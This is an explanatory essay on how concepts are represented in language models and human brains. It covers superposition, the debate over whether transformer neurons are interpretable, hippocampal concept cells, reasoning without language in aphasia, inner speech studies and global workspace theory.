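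Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that a concept in a language model usually involves many activations at once, yet in many experiments behaves approximately like a direction. Some concepts may need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle, which takes two. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers and notes on the insides of language models, consider this a minor complication. They care more that features behave linearly, and they think most of their methods would still work if features were multidimensional, but not if linearity failed.

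### Features that nobody programmed

Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) gave an early demonstration of a network developing a distributed code by itself. The network had to learn the relationships in two families of 12 people, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship such as "aunt", and the person or people who had that relationship to the first. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships, so it was a local code with no information about which people were similar.

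Each person's unit fed into a group of only six units, too few for everyone to have their own. During training, an algorithm compared the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusted each connection slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, one of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. None of these features were in the input; the network learned them because they helped to predict the answers. It also completed most of the four facts that Hinton had left out of training, although four facts make a very small test.

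In this network, the code for each *person* is distributed, since it takes several units to identify someone, but some individual units have an obvious meaning. So a distributed code can have readable units, depending on whether the units line up with the features the network uses.

### Superposition

A language model needs features for far more than nationality and generation, possibly more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition* means representing more features in a vector space than it has dimensions, by using nearly perpendicular directions.

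Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions is the sum of *d* small products, which are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel out. The typical size of the sum is 1/√*d*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Even among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the most similar pair would have a cosine of only about 0.07.

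Suppose the network reads one feature while 25 others are active, each at strength 1. Each of the 25 adds an error of about 0.01, positive or negative. The total of random errors typically grows with the square root of their number, so here it is about √25 × 0.01 = 0.05. The reading is then about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an inactive one, give or take 0.05 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 separates them almost perfectly.

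The noise depends on how many features are active, not on how many the network can represent. With 2,500 active features, the noise rises to 0.5, and about 16 percent of the inactive features would cross the threshold by chance. In a network with a million features, roughly 160,000 would wrongly appear active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with a network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, when all the features were in use at once, the network stored 30 of them, one per neuron, and mostly failed to store the rest. When the features became rarer, it packed them together, storing four features in three neurons or three in two.

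The last arrangement shows why it helps if features are rarely active. Three directions in a plane can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. When one feature is active, the other two read −0.5, and a network that sets negative values to zero removes this error completely. When two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, which is tolerable if this seldom happens.

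Superposition forces some neurons to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the example with "animal" and "large", both units are polysemantic even though the network has no more features than dimensions.

### Single neurons in the human brain

The most famous evidence of specialised neurons in people comes from patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga et al., 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients as they looked at pictures. The recordings covered 993 neurons or small clusters of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different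 pictures of the same person, animal, landmark or object. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for almost nothing else in the set. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

Neurons of this kind are now called *concept cells*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that these cells also respond to a person's spoken name, and that neighbouring cells typically respond to unrelated things. One cell fired for the actor Mr. T and for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga interpret this as an association from the patient's experience. Similarly, a cell that responds to one person may start to respond to another after the patient meets both at the same event.

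Concept cells probably form a sparse code, although they look like a local one. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. A neuron would then have a 1 percent chance of responding to anything in a set of 100 pictures. In the 2005 study, about 13 percent of neurons responded to at least one picture. Familiar pictures may raise the odds somewhat, but each cell probably also responds to many things the patient wasn't shown. Later estimates are that a given cell responds to between 0.2 and 1 percent of things, which would be 20 to 100 out of 10,000.

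### Word meaning across a population of neurons

Neurons appear much less selective in recordings made during ordinary speech. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) summarises a study in which researchers recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 epilepsy patients who were listening to 47 minutes of stories (7,346 words). They compared the activity patterns for different nouns with the vectors that GPT-2, an early language model, computes for the same nouns. Nouns with similar vectors in GPT-2 tended to produce similar patterns in the hippocampus, and the match improved as the researchers included more neurons.

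A control helps to explain this result. Simulated populations of concept cells showed almost no match with GPT-2, however many cells they included. This is expected, because a nearly local code contains little information about how similar words are. If each neuron instead carries a little information about many words, adding neurons should improve the match.

The researchers also measured how selective each neuron was. On the usual scale, a neuron that fires equally for every word scores 0, and one that fires for a single word scores close to 1. The average was 0.37, which is the score of a neuron that fires equally for 63 percent of the words and is silent for the rest. A typical simulated concept cell would score about 0.99. The recorded neurons varied widely, and some were far more selective than the average. The words that activated a given neuron most strongly were often *less* related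 to each other than randomly chosen words.

An earlier study in *Nature Neuroscience*, described in Gubailovsky's 2026 news report for TechInsider, recorded ten patients and also found that a word's meaning corresponds to a joint response of many neurons. The effect remained after the researchers removed the influence of sound and grammar.

These results are about how many neurons take part in representing a word. To test whether meanings also correspond to directions in neural activity, Yan and Hayden's team trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of words by their neural patterns. The classifier then sorted words outside its training set better than chance, so at least some aspects of meaning correspond to a consistent direction in hippocampal activity. However, the groups came from the main dimensions of GPT-2's vectors, which need not match concepts people would name.

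Individual neurons changed their preferences from one story to the next in all 15 patients, but the distances between words stayed partly the same. The correlation between stories was weak, at 0.21, but clearly above the zero expected by chance. This partly supports Smolensky's claim that the representation of coffee depends on its context.

*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports nearly the opposite. Patients learned two stories about the same person or place, and 97 percent of the neurons that responded to that person or place responded the same way in both stories. All of them did so when the patients recalled the stories.

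Part of the conflict probably comes from how the neurons were chosen. Experiments on concept cells start with neurons that respond strongly to a particular person or place, and then test how stable the response is. Studies of speech include every neuron they can record, and follow them over thousands of words in continuous speech. Gerken and colleagues (2025) used an 83-minute film instead. They found only a few neurons with a classic selective response, but could still decode which characters and settings were on screen from the activity of the whole population.

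Yan and Hayden suggest that dedicated and mixed coding lie on a continuum, with isolated pictures favouring dedicated neurons and natural speech favouring mixed ones. But selective cells can also respond to language. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People*, neurons selective for a particular noun became active again when the patient read a pronoun, such as "she", that referred to it.

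Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that concept cells provide a coarse outline of an experience and point to distributed patterns in the cortex, which hold the sensory details. Concept cells would then resemble Eliasmith's semantic pointers, except that a concept cell carries little of the content it points to.

### The dispute over neurons in language models

The *neurons* of a transformer are units in the step that transforms the vector at each position separately. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", which was the standard view at the time. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features.

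Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish this view with a 2020 paper on an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that much of the apparent mixing came from faults in early networks and weak tools. Cammarata retrained that image model with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, rather than combining unrelated things.

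The essay's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that gradually extend what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

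Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure is rough. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job. "Do it yourself" looks unrelated to "iy" until someone discovers the history that connects them, but a researcher who looks hard enough may also find a connection where none exists. So it matters whether a neuron's description predicts anything new.

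Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, tested this on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judgements were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some really were polysemantic. The forum author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked whether descriptions that work on familiar text would also hold for nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot.

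Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which tokens an activation disposes the model to produce. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. Some neurons that seem polysemantic from their inputs add a single concept. For example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John".

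The older and newer findings contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still make one consistent contribution. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which suggests a distributed code rather than a local one. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the code is still readable. Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

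The number of neurons in use at any moment is also large. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 percent of the activations in most of their model's neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. So even if every neuron has one clear function, a large model combines hundreds of thousands of them to predict a single token.

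Clean neurons would not eliminate superposition either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that contains the "John" neuron, has about 459,000 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions at each position, so at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular. Unless most neurons write copies of the same few thousand directions, their contributions must overlap, typically with a cosine of about 1/64 if the directions are random. The vector that the neurons jointly produce may therefore be a dense mixture even if each neuron can be read on its own.

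These results are compatible with the claim that thinking consists of operations on vectors, since a network with a label on every neuron would still work by multiplying and adding lists of numbers. They do cast doubt on a common picture of that claim, in which single units are meaningless and only the whole pattern can be interpreted. They are also some evidence against Smolensky's view that descriptions in terms of concepts are only approximate. If most neurons have functions that people can put into words, such descriptions apply at a lower level than he expected.

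They are still approximations. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted the activity that a model predicted from a written description of the neuron. When they counted only strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that their method could have repaired. The rest depended on details of the neuron's activity that the description had left out.

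## Whether conscious thought is made of words

People often describe the summary account as "vectors below, words above". The claim that conscious thought is made of words needs its own evidence, since conscious thought could also consist of images, feelings, or thoughts with no sensory form.

*Inner speech* is the experience of talking silently to oneself. *Inner speech and the body error theory* says that people typically experience it as speaking their own language in their own voice. It differs from the language of thought, whose symbols need not be conscious or belong to any spoken language. *Unsymbolised thinking* is the experience of having a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. One person could have all three. For example, a thought might form in an unconscious code, then reach consciousness as an English sentence on one occasion and without words on another.

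Whether people reason in a natural language, such as English, is a different question from whether their conscious thoughts come to them as words. Research on brain damage mostly answers the first question and helps somewhat with the second.

### Reasoning without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, still reason well, and that in healthy people the brain's language areas are "largely 'silent'" during reasoning. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to speech, writing and sign, and are also active when people produce sentences. If people reasoned with English words and grammar, they should need these areas to do it.

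Patients with the most severe aphasia cannot follow spoken instructions, so researchers must explain every task without words, as Fedorenko told Scientific American. Some of these patients can still solve mathematical problems, plan, work out what caused an event and judge what another person believes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere who had lost most of their grammar but could still calculate.

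Formal logic is a harder test because its structure closely resembles grammar. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Both had great difficulty telling who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, they saw how a hidden rule changed lists of numbers (for example, 1, 2, 3 became 3, 2, 1, and 8, 6 became 6, 8) and had to apply the rule to a new list. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, scores comparable to those of healthy people their age. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

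G.S. also drew diagrams of rules he had worked out, including "reverse the numbers". A drawing is a kind of report, so he seems to have had conscious access to an abstract rule that he could not have put into a grammatical sentence. Isolated words may still have helped him, since the patients' most clearly documented losses were in grammar.

Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy adults, with at least 17 doing each task. For each one, they compared a harder condition with an easier one and measured the extra response in the language areas:

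| Comparison | Extra response (percent signal change) |
|---|---|
| Reading sentences instead of nonwords | 1.55 |
| Discovering a rule instead of applying a known one | 0.26 |
| Hard instead of easy shape puzzles | 0.15 |
| Hard instead of easy logical arguments | −0.04 |

Only the first two differ reliably from zero. The last result is less informative because the logical arguments consisted of sentences, so the language areas responded strongly to both the hard and easy ones. Subtracting one response from the other would hide any contribution that language made to both. The number and shape tasks don't have this problem, because the language areas barely responded to their easy versions either.

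These results are evidence against English as the medium of logical reasoning in adults, but not against Fodor's language of thought. Kean and colleagues favour a version of Fodor's idea in which thoughts are like small computer programs that can handle probabilities. They suspect that natural language is too vague and ambiguous for formal inference. Fedorenko and colleagues similarly note that many words have several meanings, which saves effort in conversation because listeners can use the context, but that people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them.

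### What language may add

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. The patients with aphasia scored 35 percent and the others 61 percent on arranging pictures into a story, which takes reasoning but no speech. The two groups scored 81 and 84 percent, respectively, on matching photographs of faces.

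One problem with this evidence is that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas for language and reasoning together. The patients with aphasia had lesions about four times as large on average. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for lesion size, but this doesn't account for which areas were damaged. The patients with aphasia also scored about 20 points lower at spotting what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning, although this difference was not statistically significant after the adjustment. Only about five of the 37 scored in the clearly impaired range on the story task. G.S. is better evidence than any group average on whether reasoning *requires* language, because one person who reasons normally without grammar shows that grammar isn't necessary. Language could still help with reasoning, as the averages suggest.

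Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman known as Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and first encountered language at 32, when she got hearing aids. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on reasoning. She had no brain injury that could explain this, but she had missed three decades of what other people learn through language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that such deprivation is harmful, but point out that some people who grow up with little or no language still learn mathematics and reason about causes.

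The main reply to their paper comes from *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025), which argues that an ability can depend on language without using the brain's language areas. Learning a language gives people abstractions that they would be unlikely to invent themselves. Without number words, for example, people struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a culture that uses numbers. Deaf children who have had no sign language find it hard to reason about what others believe, but adults who lose language to a stroke show no marked difficulty. Language may therefore help people develop this ability without being needed for it afterwards.

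Much of the aphasia argument survives this reply. Lupyan and colleagues say that the effects of language don't imply that the medium of thinking is linguistic, and Kean and colleagues agree that language can help people learn abstract ideas. Watumull disagrees more sharply with the aphasia argument in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, holding that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them. But this view is based on aesthetics and the theory of grammar, and it would need to explain how S.A. and G.S. found their rules.

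The two sides disagree more directly about experiments in which people do a task while a second task occupies their speech. Lupyan and colleagues report that interfering with language makes it harder to learn rules and to attend to one feature of an object, such as its colour. Kean and colleagues answer that many such studies lack an equally difficult nonverbal task for comparison. They add that repeating a syllable occupies the brain areas for hearing and producing speech, not those for words and grammar.

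That second answer protects their claim about the language areas, but it doesn't show that inner speech plays no part in thinking. Inner speech has a sound, and blocking that sound may be what causes the harm. In research cited by *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, interrupting inner speech disrupted young adults' problem solving. Kean and colleagues themselves suggest that words, digits and diagrams let people offload the intermediate results of a calculation, which fits the weak reading.

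### What people report when a beeper goes off

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades studying what conscious thought is like at ordinary moments. In his method, *Descriptive Experience Sampling*, a volunteer carries a beeper that goes off at random, typically six times a day. The volunteer notes whatever they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes within 24 hours. They usually repeat this on several more days, partly because people need practice at separating what they experienced from what they assume they experienced.

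*Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) describes a volunteer, "Evelyn", who was watching a television advertisement for NetZero, an internet provider. When a beep sounded, she was wondering how much cheaper NetZero was than Cox Cable. The interviewer asked whether the thought came in words or pictures, and Evelyn could only say that she was just thinking it. She worded the thought differently each time she described it, although its meaning stayed the same. People who report inner speech, by contrast, soon become confident about the exact words.

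Unsymbolised thinking occurred in 22 percent of samples from 30 students at an American university. Individual rates ranged from 0 to 80 percent, and eight students never reported it. Inner speech varies even more. Hurlburt and colleagues (2017), in *Response*, put its frequency between near zero and nearly 100 percent, depending on the person.

The average for inner speech depends heavily on how researchers ask. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, give a figure of 20 to 25 percent of moments for Hurlburt's method. In an earlier study, students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep instead of having an interview, and reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. General questionnaires, without a beeper, give about two thirds. Hurlburt attributes the higher figures to people overestimating their inner speech until an interviewer teaches them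 to look carefully. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, dispute his comparison of the methods. One of the questionnaires asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, not what share of all moments contains speech.

The interviews could also distort the results. Many volunteers start out believing that a thought without words is impossible, and the interviewer has to help them describe one, which could influence what they report. Hurlburt and Akhter admit this and call for studies by independent researchers. Interviewers also decide which statements to disregard. When Evelyn said that she always paid attention to her crystal mug, they treated this as a generalisation and largely ignored it.

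In the early twentieth century, psychologists in Würzburg reported thoughts without images, while Edward Titchener and his colleagues at Cornell insisted that careful observers would always find at least a faint image. The two groups never settled the dispute. Hurlburt and Akhter think the volunteers in both places described the same experience and only the interpretations differed, but they concede that nobody can reliably tell a very faint image from none. Similarly, the psychologist Henry Schlinger suggests that people who report no inner speech may talk to themselves without noticing.

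The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The wide variation between people is harder to dismiss, because some volunteers reported constant inner speech and others almost none when studied with the same method.

### Whether the thought itself is conscious

In *A User's Guide to Thought and Meaning* (2012), the linguist Ray Jackendoff divides a sentence into its pronunciation, grammar and meaning, and argues that the experience of thinking most resembles the pronunciation. He calls this the Unconscious Meaning Hypothesis. Someone who silently says "bank" hears the same inner sound whether they are thinking about money or a river. On this view, they are conscious of the sound but not of the meaning that distinguishes the two thoughts.

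The hypothesis grew out of Jackendoff's *intermediate-level theory*, set out in a 1987 book. Perception proceeds in stages, and he argued that people are conscious of a middle one. In vision, they experience surfaces as seen from where they stand, rather than the raw pattern of light on the eye or the abstract knowledge of an object's full shape. In language, the middle stage is the sequence of speech sounds, which lies between raw noise and meaning.

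Jackendoff argues in *Language, Meaning, and Rational Thought* that thought is separate from language because people can express the same thought in different languages, and because apes and babies think without language. The first reason is weaker than it seems, since two people could share a thought even if each reached it through sentences of their own language, just as two computers can reach the same result with different code. The evidence from aphasia supports the separation better. Jackendoff still thinks inner speech is useful, because pronounced words act as handles that let people attend to abstract parts of a thought that would otherwise have no conscious form.

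The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further, telling Scientific American that inner speech and visual imagery are conscious, but that judgements, decisions, intentions and goals never are. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts* (2011), he argues that all our knowledge of thoughts, both our own and other people's, comes from a single "mindreading" faculty. On this view, a man who says to himself "I'd better go" interprets the words as a decision to leave, much as a listener would. He does this so quickly that he thinks he observed the decision directly.

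On this theory, people who report unsymbolised thinking are mistaken. Carruthers discussed another of Hurlburt's volunteers, "Diane", who was looking at a box of cereal and reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it. He argued that she had no such experience and had quickly attributed to herself the thought anyone would expect in that situation. People do make errors of this kind when they explain their own choices.

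Hurlburt and Akhter reply that the same argument would discredit reports of inner speech, which Carruthers accepts. They add that a person inventing a plausible story would be unlikely to choose an experience she thought impossible. This second reply is somewhat convincing for people like Evelyn, who seemed embarrassed by her description, but less so for volunteers who were comfortable with the idea from the start. More usefully, Hurlburt (2009) observes that volunteers who claimed to have directly observed one of their attitudes often backed down under questioning and called it background. This fits Carruthers's theory, but the volunteers didn't back down about unsymbolised thoughts.

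Vicente and Martínez-Manrique have proposed a compromise, in which unsymbolised thinking is inner speech that stops before the person produces any inner sound. If they are right, the experience is real and still depends on language. Gregory (2018), in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, finds this explanation attractive but raises a question about it.

Other defenders of conscious, non-sensory thought start from understanding. Hurlburt and Akhter recount Galen Strawson's example of "Empedocles leaped" and the German "Empedocles liebt" ("Empedocles loves"), which sound alike but are different to understand. If that difference is conscious, some meaning is too. A defender of Jackendoff's view can answer that the difference lies in the images and associations each sentence calls up. People with *aphantasia*, who cannot form mental images at will, may help settle this. Krempel's *Aphantasia,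 Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought* (2023) discusses them in connection with the view, dating back to Aristotle, that thought requires images. If someone had no sensory imagery of any kind, including inner sound, and still reported definite thoughts, that would be a serious problem for both Jackendoff and Carruthers.

In *How we know our conscious minds* (2009), Keith Frankish argues that people may know their unconscious thoughts by interpretation and their conscious ones by introspection. He treats deliberate thinking as a separate level of the mind, built on unconscious processes. On this view, silently saying "I'll take the train" and treating the matter as closed could be the decision itself. Against proposals of this kind, Carruthers argues that the sentence settles nothing unless the person also has an unconscious intention to stick to it.

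Carruthers's theory comes closest to the strong reading because it holds that all judgements and decisions are unconscious. But it still allows inner speech to affect decisions. Someone who silently says "the shop shuts at six" may unconsciously decide to leave because of it. To support the strong reading, we would need evidence that the person would have left at the same time without saying the sentence.

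### What "token-level" can mean for people

A language model writes one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Inner speech is roughly like this, since its words come in order and people can often quote them. Most of the other experiences in Hurlburt's samples are not like this. A mental picture has no vocabulary, and one volunteer reported thinking two unsymbolised thoughts at once, that her dragging feet sounded like an old lady's and that she should throw her dirty clothes on the pile.

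Calling all conscious thought "token-level" can therefore mean only that people can usually put it into words afterwards. The words may then come from the reporting rather than the thought, as when Evelyn gave several versions of one question. Researchers who collect only verbal reports will find words whatever the experience was like. Models raise a different problem because they are trained to produce words.

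The comparison is more useful when applied to what tokens do. Once a model has written a token, it stays in the text and affects what comes next. Similarly, a silently spoken number, a digit on paper or one of G.S.'s diagrams can keep a result available for the next step.

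## Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory explains how a thought such as the "270" in mental arithmetic becomes available to the rest of the mind, and why most of the brain's results never do. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book. Since the late 1990s, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache have developed a second version, which is about particular neurons. If the theory is right, it provides a mechanism for the summary account's claims that most thinking is unconscious and that a small selection of it becomes conscious.

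### From competition to broadcast

The idea comes from computer science. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, credits Allen Newell and his colleagues with showing the value of "blackboard" systems, in which specialised programs share one memory. To recognise speech, for example, one program might propose syllables, another words and a third grammatical phrases. None can recognise a sentence alone, but each can build on what the others write to the shared memory.

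To see roughly how the process would run in a brain, suppose someone is reading in a café when a person at the next table says the reader's name.

1. Many specialised processes run at the same time without awareness. Some recognise the printed words, some analyse the voices nearby, and some keep the reader upright.
2. Their results compete for the workspace. The reader's goals favour the book, but a sudden pain or one's own name can win without any intention to attend to it.
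3. One content wins and suppresses its rivals. The reader hears the name and loses the thread of the sentence.
4. The workspace keeps this content active and broadcasts it, which means that it makes the content available to processes throughout the brain.
5. Those processes use it in different ways. The reader can remember the event, mention it, or decide to turn around.
6. Another content soon takes its place.

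Baars compares the global workspace to a theatre. Attention is a spotlight, the conscious content is the bright spot on the stage, and the audience in the dark is made up of unconscious specialists. Unconscious processes also work behind the scenes, shaping what appears on the stage. For example, passengers on a night flight can see the cabin tilt as the plane comes in to land. Nothing in front of their eyes has changed, but signals from their organs of balance have altered what they see.

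Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody knows in advance who will have to respond. They estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds and that a conscious moment holds one to four unrelated items. The capacity may be small because each broadcast reaches the whole system, so two at once would interfere with each other, like two alarms with different meanings.

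Stan Franklin's group built a program with this design for the US Navy. It negotiated new postings with sailors by email, and it broadcast the content of each message to many small programs, which responded if they could contribute. The program shows that the design can do useful work, but not that brains use it.

### Ignition

Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache identify the workspace with a network of pyramidal neurons that have long axons, the fibres that carry signals to other cells (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). These neurons occur throughout the cortex but are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal areas. They connect regions that otherwise work separately, and they amplify and sustain one representation at a time.

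Baars and colleagues think a broadcast can start anywhere in the cortex or the thalamus, a relay structure beneath it. For example, what a person sees might be broadcast from visual cortex. Evidence against a special role for prefrontal cortex therefore counts more against the neuronal version than against theirs.

The neuronal version also predicts that a stimulus someone fails to notice causes a wave of activity in specialised circuits that quickly dies away. If the stimulus reaches awareness, activity should suddenly grow after about 250 milliseconds, spread across the brain and sustain itself. This process, called *ignition*, should be all-or-none.

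A calculation shows how a gradual input can have an all-or-none effect. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, so that its activity at each step equals the input plus the square of its activity one step earlier, up to a maximum of 1. With an input of 0.2, activity goes from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.26 and levels off at about 0.28. With an input of 0.3, it goes from 0.30 to 0.39 to 0.45 and keeps growing until it reaches 1. The tipping point is an input of 0.25. If the input then stops, activity of 0.28 falls to 0.08, then 0.01, and dies out, whereas activity of 1 continues until something suppresses it. Close to the tipping point, a little random noise can determine whether the same input ignites the group.

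### Selection, broadcast and summary

Although people often describe the contents of the workspace as a summary, the theory doesn't require them to be one. Suppose 20 unconscious processes each produce a vector of 1,000 numbers. Three different things could happen to these vectors:

- *Selection* keeps one vector and drops the other 19.
- *Compression* reduces a vector to something shorter, such as ten numbers or a single word.
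- *Broadcast* sends a vector, long or short, to all the other processes.

Selecting one of the 20 vectors removes 95 percent of the numbers but leaves the winning vector complete. A workspace could then broadcast all 1,000 of that vector's numbers without containing any summary. A system could also summarize without selecting, by averaging the 20 vectors into one, or summarize without broadcasting, by compressing a vector and sending it only to the processes that produce speech. This last case is close to the strong reading's account of conscious thought.

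So the theory supports part of claim 3, that the accessible part of thinking is small and selected, but leaves open whether it is also compressed. Crick and Koch's "executive summary" and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "consciousness prior" both add compression.

The theory doesn't entail claim 1 either. The blackboard in an early speech recogniser held symbols, and competition and broadcast work the same way with symbols as with vectors. Dehaene and Naccache think that human conscious thought depends on something like a language of thought. In their view it runs on continuous neural activity, but its contents behave like symbols because each is either present or absent.

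The theory contradicts only claim 4, because it holds that processes that receive a broadcast go on to use it. Most of the evidence for the theory doesn't directly test whether they do. When a scan shows that a visible word activates more of the brain than an invisible one, this suggests that information about the word has spread, but it doesn't show what each area does with the information or whether the person would have acted differently without it.

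### Stimuli at the edge of awareness

In *backward masking*, an experimenter flashes a word and immediately follows it with a scrambled image, which keeps people from noticing the word. Baars describes a 2001 brain-imaging study by Dehaene and colleagues in which masked words activated only the areas of visual cortex that recognise words. When people could see the same words, those areas responded more strongly, and parietal and prefrontal cortex became active too. By 2005, more than a dozen studies had found this pattern, some using sounds or pain instead of pictures.

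Masking is good evidence that the brain can identify a word without awareness, although identifying a word is much simpler than reasoning through several steps. It is weaker evidence about what the extra activity does, because people who see a word can also think about it, remember it and prepare an answer, and any of these could activate the front of the brain.

The *attentional blink* suggests a bottleneck. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items and spot the first, they often miss the second if it follows within about half a second. According to workspace theory, the first target occupies the workspace, and the activity caused by the second fades before the workspace is free. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) summarises experiments in which people saw a word in such a stream on some trials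 and missed the same word on others. More than 250 milliseconds after the word appeared, the brain's response was either fully present or absent, in line with what people reported.

Dehaene and Naccache point to two other signs of a bottleneck. People concentrating on a ball game can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. When two tasks follow each other closely, the first can delay the second by hundreds of milliseconds. All these effects show that people can't do everything at once, but some of the limit could come from making decisions or forming memories rather than from becoming aware of something.

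Sergent and colleagues tried to separate awareness from reporting. They used 64 scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 20 people listening to continuous noise. Sometimes a vowel sounded in the noise for a fifth of a second. The vowels had five levels of loudness relative to the noise, from nearly inaudible to fairly clear, with 160 trials at each level. In one session, the participants named each vowel and rated how well they had heard it.

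The variation in responses across trials can help show whether awareness is all-or-none, but the average response can't. If a faint vowel produces a response of 5 on every trial, the average is 5. If it produces 10 on half the trials and 0 on the rest, the average is also 5. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the trials spread around their average, is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. An all-or-none process should therefore produce the most variable responses to sounds that people hear about half the time.

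For roughly the first 250 milliseconds, louder vowels produced stronger responses. Between about 250 and 700 milliseconds, the responses varied most for vowels near the threshold of hearing, and they split into a high group and a low group. The split also predicted which vowels people said they had heard. When one heard and one unheard vowel were picked at random, a score based on the split was higher for the heard one more than 75 percent of the time. The researchers set up the score without using anyone's answers.

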